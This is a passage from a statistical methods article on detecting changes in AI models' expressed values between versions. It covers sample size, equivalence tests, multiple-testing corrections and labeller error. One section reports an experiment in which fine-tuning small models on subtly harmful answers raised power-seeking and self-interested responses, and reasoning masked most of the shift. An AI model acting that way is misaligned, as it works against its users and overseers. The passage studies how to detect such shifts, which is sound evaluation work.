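The minimum detectable change on self-interest was between about 3 and 11 points, depending mostly on how often the model gave aligned answers to begin with. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gave aligned answers about 95% of the time when it reasoned before answering. The variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is small at that rate, so a change of about 3 points was detectable. Qwen gave aligned answers about 85% of the time with reasoning off, and Llama 3.1 8B did so about 63% of the time. For these, the minimum was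 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point change would take 50 to 140 stems. For the 35 harmful requests, the minimum was 11 to 23 points.

Published rates of misalignment are often far below these limits. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. One well-known evaluation uses eight questions, so even thousands of replies provide only eight independent observations.

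A null test only detects noise that differs between its two samples. Kaplan's readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points from one rented server to another, and a null test run on a single server would miss that variation. Someone with deployment logs could run two null tests. Splitting one week's users in half at random checks the standard errors, and comparing two weeks of the same model shows how much the profile moves when only the users and the season change.

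### Noise from the choice of labeller

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about where the noise comes from. Messing had three language models judge whether answers to a safety benchmark were acceptable. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. In safety and political applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for such choices, so the true uncertainty was two to three times what the usual ones implied.

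A larger sample makes ordinary confidence intervals less reliable when all the judgments come from one judge and one prompt. Messing calculated 95% intervals this way on matches from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. With 100 matches, the intervals contained the average across all the judges and prompts about 95% of the time. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result from that one judge and prompt.

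The two findings are compatible. Kaplan used the same classifier to compare two configurations, so if it was too strict, most of that error affected both and cancelled. Messing estimated how far a score would change with another judge. Someone who reports that 5% of conversations express caution therefore needs Messing's wider interval. The narrower interval is usually fair for a difference between two versions, provided that the same labeller scored both and made the same kinds of mistakes on each.

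### A 30-point change that the test missed

Kaplan also caused a real change to check whether the test would detect it. He trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions and varied how many of the answers were subtly harmful. He compared these with a copy trained only on correct answers, since any extra training can change a model. The table shows the change in the rate of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

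| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (doesn't reason first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful, Qwen's answers had moved by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and by 30.4 points with reasoning off, although the weights were the same. The minimum detectable change with reasoning on was 3.2 points, so the test could easily have detected a 30-point change, but the answers hardly changed in that setting. Measurements of the model's internal activity did show a change at 75%, where a reading associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful copy.

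A little reasoning hid most of the effect. In a separate run at 75%, the drop was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points when the model first reasoned for up to 256 tokens, a limit that often cut it off before it had finished. The model doesn't seem to have been concealing bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests either that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning allows the original safety training to take effect again. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the change, which fits the first explanation better, though that result is uncertain.

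The experiment covers two small models and changes that Kaplan made on purpose, so larger models may behave differently. A minimum detectable change applies only to the settings and values tested. Averaging over many values can hide a change. In a preliminary run on seven tendencies, the fully harmful copy's overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was not significant, while its score on self-interest fell by about 18.

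### Significant differences that don't matter

Deployment samples are often large enough to make even very small changes statistically significant. With 300,000 independent conversations per version, a value expressed in 5% of conversations has to change by only 0.16 percentage points for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 30 million, a change of 0.016 points is enough, which is fewer than two conversations in ten thousand. Two versions of a model are hardly ever identical in any respect, so with enough data nearly every common value will show a significant change.

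A small sample has the reverse effect, because it makes almost any two versions look the same. "No significant difference" may mean only that the analyst collected too little data. To support a claim that nothing important changed, the analyst needs an *equivalence test*:

1. Choose a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change.
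3. Conclude that the versions are equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a large rise and the other to rule out a large fall.

For helpfulness in the two Sonnets, the 90% interval for the fall runs from 1.52 to 1.88 points if the conversations are independent. If the analyst sets a margin of 2 points, below which a change is too small to matter, the versions are equivalent even though the difference is highly significant. With a margin of 1 point, the same data would show a fall that matters. With a design effect of 3, the interval would run from 1.39 to 2.01 points, just past the 2-point margin, so the data would no longer show equivalence.

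Kaplan reports every null result as the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. This separates results that would otherwise all be reported as "no significant change". For Qwen at 75% harmful with reasoning on, the range is ±2.9 points, so a change of 5 points is very unlikely in that setting. At 25% harmful with reasoning off, the measured change of −4.7 points was not significant either, but the range is ±9.2 points, so a substantial decline remains possible.

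The analyst should set the margin before seeing the results. Kaplan treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but acknowledges that he didn't formally fix that threshold before measuring. The sample also has to be large enough for the margin. If the true change is zero, the margin must be at least 2.9 standard errors to give an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. For a value expressed in 5% of conversations, with 5,000 independent conversations per version, that is about 1.3 points, nearly the same as the smallest change the sample could detect.

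## How can thousands of values be tested without many false alarms?

The sample sizes and margins worked out so far are for one value, but the 2025 Claude data contain 3,307. If nothing has changed between two versions and an analyst tests every value at the 5% level, about 165 tests will come out significant by chance. Some of these results are bound to look related, such as three kinds of caution that all seem to have risen, so the analyst could easily write a convincing report about them.

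### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This *Bonferroni correction* limits the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false alarm, to 5%. It works no matter how the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

Huang and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction to their residuals and treated only those above 4.33 as significant. That threshold corresponds to 3,307 tests, one for each value the model expressed. Dividing 0.05 by 3,307 gives 0.000015, which is about how often a normally distributed statistic lands more than 4.33 standard errors from zero in either direction. But their tables cross the model's values with tasks or with the values users expressed, so they have far more than 3,307 cells. With 2,483 user values,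 a full table of model values against user values would have 8.2 million cells and need a threshold of about 5.8. The associations they highlight have residuals above 20 and would pass either threshold. For a comparison of two versions, 4.33 is the right threshold because there is one test per value.

The correction makes real changes harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a change has to be 5.17 standard errors, compared with 2.8 without the correction. With 5,000 independent conversations per version, the minimum detectable change for helpfulness rises from 2.4 points to 4.4. Detecting a 2.4-point change would take 3.4 times as many conversations.

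Some values are too rare to pass the test. Suppose a value appears in 17 conversations, all with the new version, and the samples from the two versions are equally large. The probability of a split this one-sided in either direction by chance is 2 × 0.5¹⁷, or 0.0000153, just above the limit of 0.0000151. An analyst can therefore drop every value with 17 or fewer appearances in total before testing and divide the 5% by the number of values that remain. This doesn't bias the results, because the combined total doesn't show which version expressed the value more often.

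### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Someone who wants a list of values worth examining can usually tolerate a few false alarms among many real changes. The usual way to limit the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of findings that are false, is the procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*th smallest with *k* × 5%/*m*.
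3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit, and report the *k* values with the smallest p-values.

The table applies this to ten invented p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.035 | no |
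| 8 | 0.34 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | no |

The fifth-ranked p-value is the last one within its limit, so the analyst reports the first five changes, including the fourth, whose p-value is above its own limit. The analyst would report two changes with the Bonferroni correction and six with no correction.

The procedure is more lenient when more values have changed. With 3,307 values, the limit for the smallest p-value is the same as under Bonferroni, but if 200 values pass, the limit for the largest p-value among them is 0.003, or about 3 standard errors instead of 4.33. If no values changed, every finding is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of reporting any finding, which the procedure also keeps to 5%.

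*Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) points out that a guarantee for the list of individual values doesn't carry over when researchers group their findings afterwards. Suppose tests flag 100 values as changed, and five are false alarms. If the 95 real changes fall in three clusters of the value tree and the false alarms fall in five other clusters, one in each, a report that eight clusters changed is wrong about five of them.

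Correcting for multiple tests also doesn't remove the misleading falls caused by closure. The shares do fall, so with enough data all of these tests will be significant, and none will be a false positive in the statistical sense. The tests should therefore use conversation rates.

### Working down the tree

*Hierarchical testing* starts with the broadest groups of values and tests the members of a group only if the group shows a change. This avoids thousands of tests within groups that show no change and ties each finding to a specific level of the hierarchy.

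Nicolai Meinshausen's 2008 method controls the family-wise error rate over the whole tree. *Efficient Multiple Testing Adjustment for Hierarchical Inference* (2021) describes it as essentially a Bonferroni correction at each level. On the Claude tree, the p-value threshold would be about 0.01 for the five categories, 0.0019 for the 26 clusters, 0.00019 for the 266 narrower clusters and 0.000015 for single values. A group's adjusted p-value also can't be lower than its parent's. A change in a single value is therefore no more likely to be detected than under Bonferroni, but if the data are too sparse to identify that value, the analyst may still learn that something in its cluster changed. Later methods pass unused error allowance down the tree and detect somewhat more changes.

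Daniel Yekutieli's method, also from 2008, controls the false discovery rate in a tree of categories. It applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the top categories, then separately to the members of each category that passed, and repeats this at each lower level. The false discovery rate can cover different sets of findings in the tree, so Yekutieli distinguished rates for the whole tree, for one level, and for the most specific findings reached. According to Bogomolov and colleagues, the method relies on very strong independence assumptions.

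Testing only within promising groups creates selection bias. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011; journal version 2014) gives an extreme example with 100 groups of two hypotheses and no real effects. A researcher selects every group containing a p-value below 0.05, then applies Bonferroni at 5% within each. About a tenth of the groups are selected, and about half of those produce a false finding. Before selection, each group had only a 5% chance of producing one, but selection discarded most of the groups that had none.

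One way to limit false alarms is to multiply the 5% false discovery rate used within each selected group by the fraction of groups selected. Suppose the five top-level categories have these p-values: protective 0.003, social 0.015, epistemic 0.20, practical 0.45 and personal 0.70. Benjamini-Hochberg selects two of the five, protective and social, so the tests within each of them use 5% × 2/5, or 2%. If the six clusters of protective values have p-values of 0.0005, 0.004, 0.011, 0.030, 0.40 and 0.80, Benjamini-Hochberg selects four of them at 5% but only two at 2%.

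This adjustment controls the fraction of findings that are false, averaged over the selected groups, which can differ greatly from the fraction in the pooled list. In one of Benjamini and Bogomolov's examples, 36 groups have one correct finding each, and four groups have ten findings each, half of them false. The average over groups is 5%, but 20 of the 76 findings, or 26%, are false. The average suits an analyst who reports on each category separately, but one who publishes a single list of changed values needs the pooled rate.

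Bogomolov and colleagues' TreeBH extends the method to trees with any number of levels. Each family of hypotheses is tested at 5% multiplied by the fraction that passed in each family above it. In the example, 2 of 5 categories and 2 of 6 protective clusters passed, so the next level is tested at 5% × 2/5 × 2/6, or 0.67%. If 5 of 10 narrower clusters then pass, their individual values are tested at 0.33%. In a family of 12 values, the smallest p-value needs to be below 0.00028, a limit about 18 times as lenient as 0.000015.

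| Method | What it keeps to 5% | Condition on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false finding | None |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Expected false fraction of all findings | Independence or positive dependence |
| Meinshausen | Chance of any false finding in the tree | None, if each group's p-value is valid |
| Yekutieli | Expected false fraction in the tree or part of it | Strong independence |
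| Benjamini and Bogomolov | Expected false fraction, averaged over selected groups | Independence between groups |
| TreeBH | A similar average at each level | Positive dependence |

The tree helps only when changes are concentrated. If a single value changed, its p-value is combined with those of 11 unchanged values in its narrow cluster, then with those of nine unchanged clusters, and then with those of five more at the level above. The usual way of combining p-values multiplies the value's p-value by 12, 10 and 6 in these steps. The result for its category, which is tested alongside four unchanged categories, must then be at most 1%. The value therefore needs a p-value of about 0.000014, much the same as under Bonferroni. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) calls this a dilution effect and describes it as a problem for all hierarchical methods.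 In its experiments, Yekutieli's method could do better than a non-hierarchical competitor when the effects were highly concentrated in the tree, but did worse when they were more spread out.

A safety team that worries about particular values, such as dominance, should therefore name them in advance and test them separately. The team could split a 5% error allowance, giving 1 percentage point to twenty named values and 4 to the rest of the tree. Each named value would then have a p-value threshold of 0.0005, which corresponds to a shift of about 3.5 standard errors.

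### When a rise and a fall cancel

A hierarchical test can stop too early if it uses only a group's total to decide whether to test the values within it. Suppose that, in 10,000 independent conversations per version, honesty rises from 5% to 6% and accuracy falls from 6% to 5%. Each change is 3.1 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.0019. If the two values belong to the same group, their changes cancel out in the total, and the analyst doesn't test them individually.

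TreeBH normally avoids this by calculating each group's p-value from those of its members. It uses a rule R. J. Simes published in 1986, which multiplies the *j*th smallest of the *k* members' p-values by *k*/*j* and takes the smallest result. This tests whether any member changed, in either direction. If honesty and accuracy, each with a p-value of 0.0019, share a cluster with eight values that show only noise, the cluster's p-value is the smaller of 0.0019 × 10 and 0.0019 × 10/2, or about 0.01.

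A *joint test* also ignores direction. It divides each member's change by its standard error, squares the results and compares their sum with a chi-square distribution, after allowing for correlations between members. The table compares all three tests for a cluster of ten values, assuming for simplicity that the members' errors are independent and their standard errors are equal.

| What happens in the cluster | p-value for the total | Simes | Joint test |
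|---|---|---|---|
| One value rises by 3.1 standard errors and one falls by 3.1; four others rise by 1 and four fall by 1 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| One value rises by 4 standard errors; four others rise by 1, four fall by 1 and one stays the same | 0.21 | 0.0006 | 0.008 |
| All ten rise by 1 standard error | 0.0016 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

The total is the only test that detects a small rise shared by all ten values. A new release could well produce such a rise, for example by making the model slightly more cautious in every respect. Simes is best for a single large change, and the joint test is best when several values move in different directions. An analyst who doesn't know what to expect can run Simes and the total at 2.5% each and examine the individual values if either is significant. An unchanged total is evidence that the model expresses the group as often as before, though individual values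 may still have changed.

*A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses* (2019) works in the other direction, starting from individual bacteria and moving up to find the groups that drive an association with disease. It uses its own error measure, the false assignment rate.

### Tests that depend on one another

Benjamini-Hochberg is proven to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have a kind of positive dependence called PRDS. Roughly, PRDS requires that when the p-value of an unchanged value is higher, the other p-values do not tend to be lower. Value profiles can break this condition because the same conversations supply the data for every value, and some values tend to appear together while others replace each other. When the tests use shares, closure adds negative dependence, since a rise in one share must lower others.

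If any form of dependence between the tests is possible, the guaranteed limit on the false discovery rate grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* for *m* tests. For 3,307 tests this factor is 8.7, so running the procedure at 5% only guarantees a rate of at most 43%. Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 correction restores the 5% limit by running the procedure at 5%/8.7, or 0.58%. Researchers rarely use the correction because it reduces power so much, according to *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2022).

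The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can exceed its nominal false discovery rate when tests are correlated, even with the two-sided tests on roughly normal statistics used in most comparisons of two rates. Statisticians long believed it was safe for such tests, but *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample, found by GPT-5.6 Pro. In it, 96% of the hypotheses have no real effect, and one hidden factor pushes their test statistics in one direction and those of the real effects in the other. At some values of the factor, more real effects pass, which loosens the threshold for every hypothesis when the statistics for those with no effect are also more likely to be far from zero. The false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% at a nominal 1%.

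That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found worse cases. At a nominal 5%, the false discovery rate can reach 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. These are lower bounds on the worst case, so other correlations could push the rate higher. Lei also proved that the worst-case rate can be any multiple of the nominal level if that level is low enough, so no single safety factor works at every level. Still, these examples were built to make the procedure fail. For an analyst who uses it at 5% on two-sided tests, ignoring repeat users is probably a bigger risk, because it makes every p-value too small.

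The negative dependence from closure matters mainly for short lists, because the average correlation between shares is close to zero in long lists. Its effect also depends on the type of test. A two-sided test gives the same p-value for a rise and an equal fall, so for any two values, a correlation of −0.25 has the same effect as one of +0.25. With only two shares, one rises by exactly as much as the other falls, so the two tests have identical p-values. But with three or more shares that all correlate negatively, flipping signs can't make every correlation positive, so the standard proof doesn't apply.

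One-sided tests, such as tests of whether each share rose, are more vulnerable to negative dependence. Chi and colleagues list multinomial counts, which a fixed number of independent mentions would produce, among their examples of such dependence. They show that it can make the Simes and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures exceed their nominal error rates, but only by modest factors that don't grow with the number of tests.

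Simes has stronger theoretical support for two-sided tests. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (Zhang, 2026) proves that, for any fixed number of tests, Simes is valid under every pattern of correlation once the significance level is low enough. The proof doesn't give a number for "low enough", but a separate computer-assisted argument establishes validity at 5% for three tests. The general case is still open. These results concern the chance of a false alarm when no values have changed, so they don't justify using Benjamini-Hochberg when some have.

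P-values at different levels of a tree are also dependent, because a group's p-value is calculated from those of its members. TreeBH allows any dependence between a hypothesis and its ancestors, but requires positive dependence between the hypothesis and the other members of its ancestors' families. Bogomolov and colleagues provide a stricter version that works under any dependence, but they don't think most applications need it. Their simulations support the standard version under several kinds of dependence.

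An analyst can check the whole procedure with a null test, which involves splitting one unchanged model's users into random halves several hundred times and running every test and correction on each split. The procedure should report any shift in no more than about 5% of the splits. This check accounts for whatever dependence the conversations contain, but it can't reproduce failures like Dobriban's, which occur only when some values really change and others don't.

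### E-values and closed testing

Recent methods avoid the problem of dependence by replacing p-values with *e-values*. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the payoff from a one-dollar bet against that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no money on average, so the chance of a payoff of 20 dollars or more is at most 1 in 20. An e-value of 20 or more therefore justifies rejecting the hypothesis at the 5% level.

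The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg, called e-BH, finds the largest *k* for which the *k* largest e-values are all at least *m*/(*k* × 5%), and reports those *k* results. This controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests, but it requires strong evidence. With *m* = 3,307 values, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 66,140, and 100 findings need about 661 or more each. E-values can also suit repeated testing as data arrives, which matters for monitoring a model in use.

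Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, combined e-values with *closed testing*, an older method in which a researcher rejects a hypothesis only after rejecting every combination of hypotheses that includes it. In their version, every possible set *S* of values gets an e-value for the claim that nothing in *S* changed. The analyst may report a list *R* if, for every set *S*,

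e-value of *S* ≥ (fraction of *R* that lies in *S*) / 5%.

One of these sets, unknown to the analyst, contains exactly the values that didn't change. For that set, the fraction of *R* in *S* is the fraction of false findings, so it is at most 5% times the e-value. The e-value averages at most 1, so the false fraction averages at most 5%. Xu and colleagues proved that every valid method of controlling the false discovery rate is a special case of this one. Several lists can satisfy the condition, and the analyst may choose among them after seeing the data.

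They used this principle to improve the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, and *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) did the same for Benjamini-Hochberg. Both improved versions always report at least as many findings as the originals. The table shows how many findings each method reported at 5% on three standard data sets.

| Data set | Tests | Benjamini-Yekutieli | Closed version | Benjamini-Hochberg | Closed version |
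|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example data from the fdrtool software | 4,289 | 129 | 145 | 767 | 801 |
| Van de Vijver, breast cancer genes | 4,919 | 614 | 677 | 1,340 | 1,412 |
| Golub, leukaemia genes | 7,128 | 617 | 648 | 1,249 | 1,275 |

Closed Benjamini-Hochberg reports 2% to 5% more findings here than ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg, and Goeman notes that it gains most when many hypotheses are false. Its proof assumes the same positive dependence between tests, so it adds little protection against false alarms. The closed Benjamini-Yekutieli method controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, but it still reports only about a fifth to a half as many findings as ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg.

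*Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) presents another method, which adjusts the limit for each hypothesis separately. The method performs about as well as Benjamini-Hochberg in experiments and has a proven guarantee, but Goeman points out that it requires knowing the precise form of the dependence. For value profiles, an analyst would have to estimate that dependence from the conversations.

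### Trees built from the data

The guarantees for hierarchical testing assume that the tree doesn't depend on the differences being tested. Suppose none of the 3,307 values changed, and someone puts the 66 values with the largest apparent rises into a new cluster. This top 2% will average 2.4 standard errors above zero by chance alone. If their errors are independent, the cluster's total will be nearly 20 standard errors above zero, and no correction for multiple tests will prevent the false alarm.

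An analyst might let the results shape the tree without meaning to, for example by moving a value to another cluster after noticing that it rose with the values there, or by trying several trees and keeping the one with the clearest results. Grouping values by how often they appear together is safer if the calculation ignores which version each conversation came from. *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) notes a similar practice in regression problems, where researchers often build the tree from the explanatory variables without using the outcome.

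The 2025 Claude tree mostly avoids the problem because the software grouped values by the meaning of their names. But those names came from the conversations, so if the analyst rebuilt the tree with each release, new names could shift the boundaries between clusters. A cluster might then seem to grow because it had absorbed a neighbouring one.

The best solution is to freeze the tree before collecting data from the new version. The analyst also needs a rule for labels that appear later, such as assigning each one to the existing cluster closest in meaning, without looking at its counts. If no earlier tree exists, the analyst can build one from half of the users and run the tests on the other half. Splitting by user rather than by conversation prevents one person's conversations from influencing both halves. Halving the test data raises the minimum detectable change by about 41%. *Hierarchical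 Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (2013) combines the results of many random splits, so that they don't depend on a single split.

### Testing a few summary axes

An analyst can also avoid thousands of tests by summarising each profile on a few axes, as Anthropic did with four in its 2026 comparison. An axis is a weighted combination of values, such as one that counts caution positively and directness negatively. With four axes, the Bonferroni threshold is 2.5 standard errors instead of 4.33. Detecting a change of the same size relative to its standard error then takes about 42% as many conversations. Combining many small changes on one axis can help even more, as with the ten changes in the table that were each only one standard error.

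An axis detects a change only if the change moves the profile along it. If honesty and accuracy have equal positive weights, a rise in one and an equal fall in the other cancel, just as they do in a cluster's total. An axis that gives the two values opposite weights would detect that shift very well, but the analyst would have to think of it beforehand. Rare values hardly affect the score on any broad axis, so dominance could double in frequency without noticeably changing the score.

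Axes are therefore well suited to testing for expected changes, and the tree can search for others. Of a 5% error allowance, the analyst could give 1% to the four axes together, which sets the threshold for each at about 3 standard errors, and 4% to the tree. The axes' weights have to be fixed in advance for the same reason as the tree. If the analyst chooses an axis because it separates two samples, then tests it on those same samples, it will show a difference even when they are random halves of an unchanged model's traffic.

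## Could the labelling have changed instead of the model?

No statistical correction helps if the labeller makes different mistakes on the two versions. If it labels the new version's answers as cautious slightly too often, it produces a false rise in caution that becomes more statistically significant as the sample grows.

### How labelling errors produce a false shift

A labeller can miss a value that an answer expresses, or mark one that it doesn't. *Sensitivity* is the fraction of conversations with the value that the labeller marks. *Specificity* is the fraction of conversations without the value that it correctly leaves unmarked. The truth here is what a careful human reader would find, since expressed values have no other standard. The rate that the labeller reports is

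observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose both versions of a model express caution in 2% of conversations, and the labeller's sensitivity is 80% for both. The labeller sometimes mistakes the new version's more formal style for caution, so its specificity is 99% on the old version and 98% on the new one.

| Per 10,000 conversations | Old version | New version |
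|---|---|---|
| Conversations that express caution | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly marked | 160 | 160 |
| Wrongly marked | 98 | 196 |
| Observed rate | 2.58% | 3.56% |

Caution seems to have risen by 38%, although nothing changed. With 100,000 independent conversations per version, the gap is nearly 13 standard errors.

Rare values are the most vulnerable, because false marks come from the conversations that lack the value. If the true rate were 50%, the same drop in specificity would raise the observed rate only from 40.5% to 41%. For a value like dominance, which appears in about 0.01% of conversations, one false mark in every 10,000 conversations would roughly double the observed rate.

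### When the errors cancel

The same formula can be written as a straight line:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J is *Youden's index*, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that marks at random. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, the false marks cancel and the observed difference is J times the true one. With a J of 0.79, a true rise from 2% to 4% appears as a rise from 2.58% to 4.16%. A labeller with the same error rates on both versions can therefore make a real shift look smaller, but it can't create the appearance of a shift when there is none.

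Psychologists call the equivalent property of a questionnaire *measurement invariance*. A questionnaire has it if people with the same level of a trait tend to get the same score, whichever group they are in. Psychologists usually check whether the same items go together in every group (configural invariance), whether scores respond equally strongly to the trait (metric invariance), and whether people with equal levels of the trait have equal expected scores (scalar invariance). Comparing group averages requires all three. For a labeller, metric invariance roughly corresponds to an equal J, and scalar invariance also requires an equal rate of false marks. In the caution example, J only falls from 0.79 to 0.78, but the rate of false marks doubles.

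Replacing the labeller or rewording its prompt can easily break invariance. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) had language models rescore the same answers and summaries on nine quality ratings, each from 0 to 1. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, eight of the nine averages rose, by 0.02 to 0.07. When Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but told it to choose the lower score if torn, eight averages fell, by 0.04 to 0.23.

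Even an unchanged labeller may label one model's writing more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two judges on answers to benchmark questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than chance. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind.

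The language of a conversation can have a similar effect. Anthropic's 2026 comparison covered twenty languages. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the company checked its labels by manual review and by translating 800 conversations into eight languages. A consistent labeller should give a conversation and its translation the same labels, but a translation may lose a polite form or a joke, and it may not resemble what people write in that language. Anthropic didn't rule out some remaining bias.

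The Decoder also reports that the labeller was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under comparison. Huang and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in 2025. They thought Claude might be predisposed to find helpfulness because its training emphasises it, but might also understand Claude's answers better than another labeller would. Most of the error cancels when the models are compared if the labeller overcounts helpfulness equally in all of them, but not if it does so mainly in answers that resemble its own.

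Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4 31B, didn't seem to favour Gemma 3, a model from the same family. Its raw marks put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 11.5 points on biology, close to Mistral Large's result. This is only one comparison, and it concerns correct answers, so it is weak evidence about how a judge labels values. An analyst can test for family bias by relabelling a sample with another developer's model and checking whether the difference between versions remains. If the conversations can't leave the company, an open-weight model on the company's own servers can relabel them.

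### What the 2025 checks cover

Six people reviewed the output of Huang and colleagues' labeller on 80 conversations. They thought of the values they would have listed, then checked whether the output covered them and whether its reasoning inferred too much or too little. They accepted the values in 79 of the 80 conversations (98.8%).

The labels are therefore plausible, and the reviewers did look for missed values. But they gave each conversation one overall verdict, so the 98.8% figure doesn't measure sensitivity or specificity for any particular value. A list of four reasonable values could pass even if the answer also expressed a fifth. People also tend to agree with a finished list more than they would if they had first written their own.

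Eighty conversations are also too few to measure errors on uncommon values. A value with a true rate of 2% would appear in one or two of them. Even if the labeller never wrongly marked that value in the rest, its false-positive rate could be nearly 4%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 human-labelled conversations.

The check can't rule out a labelling error even for helpfulness, the most common value. It fell from 24.0% to 22.3% between the two Sonnets, and a drop in the labeller's sensitivity from 90% to 84% would explain that. Reviewers found helpfulness particularly hard to judge because they struggled to separate an assistant's ordinary helpfulness from something exceptional.

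The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. Users had submitted the 80 conversations as feedback, and those users may not be typical. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who's in Charge?* that the mix of people who give feedback on Claude may change over time.

A judge with low sensitivity can miss most of the cases it should mark. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that handle transactions, examines a language-model judge with a sensitivity of about 20%. If such a judge makes no false marks, the true rate is about five times the reported one. This factor is only a rough illustration, because the 20% refers to types of problem and not to individual messages. If the reported rate is zero, multiplying by five still gives zero, so only human labels can put an upper limit on the true rate.

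### A filter that depends on the answer

The subjectivity filter can also create a false shift, because it determines which conversations are in the denominator. Reviewers checked it on 90 conversations and found that it put 97.8% on the right side of the line and gave 94.4% the exact score on its four-level scale. (The paper's main text gives the accuracy of the yes-or-no decision as 94%, which appears to be the figure for exact scores.)

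The filter read the whole conversation, including the model's answers. Its prompt classifies a question about the symptoms of diabetes as mostly objective, and personalised recommendations as mostly subjective. If a new version answers the diabetes question and then suggests a plan for the user's own situation, the same question may now pass the filter.

Suppose 440 of 1,000 conversations pass the filter with the old version, and the model expresses caution in 44 of them, or 10%. With the new version, 60 more conversations pass, and the model expresses caution in none of the added ones. The rate falls to 44 out of 500, or 8.8%, although the model expresses caution in the same conversations as before. Applying the filter only to the user's first message avoids this, because the model's responses then can't affect which conversations pass.

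### Relabelling with one frozen labeller

If the old conversations still exist, an analyst can run the same labeller and prompt on conversations from both periods, ideally after shuffling them together and removing the version names. A company may update or retire a commercial model, so an open-weight labeller, whose weights the analyst can store, is safer.

If the old conversations are gone, a set of human-labelled examples can show whether the labeller has changed. Li had the current labeller rescore such examples at regular intervals. The examples and their human labels stay the same, so only a change in the labeller can systematically change the gap between its scores and the human labels. With 200 examples and one rescoring for every five new items, Li's method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 examples and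 a quarter as many rescorings, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each type of text.

Neither remedy would remove the false rise in the caution example, because the labeller there never changed and would score the old examples as before. To discover that it misreads the new version's style, someone has to label some of the new version's conversations by hand.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

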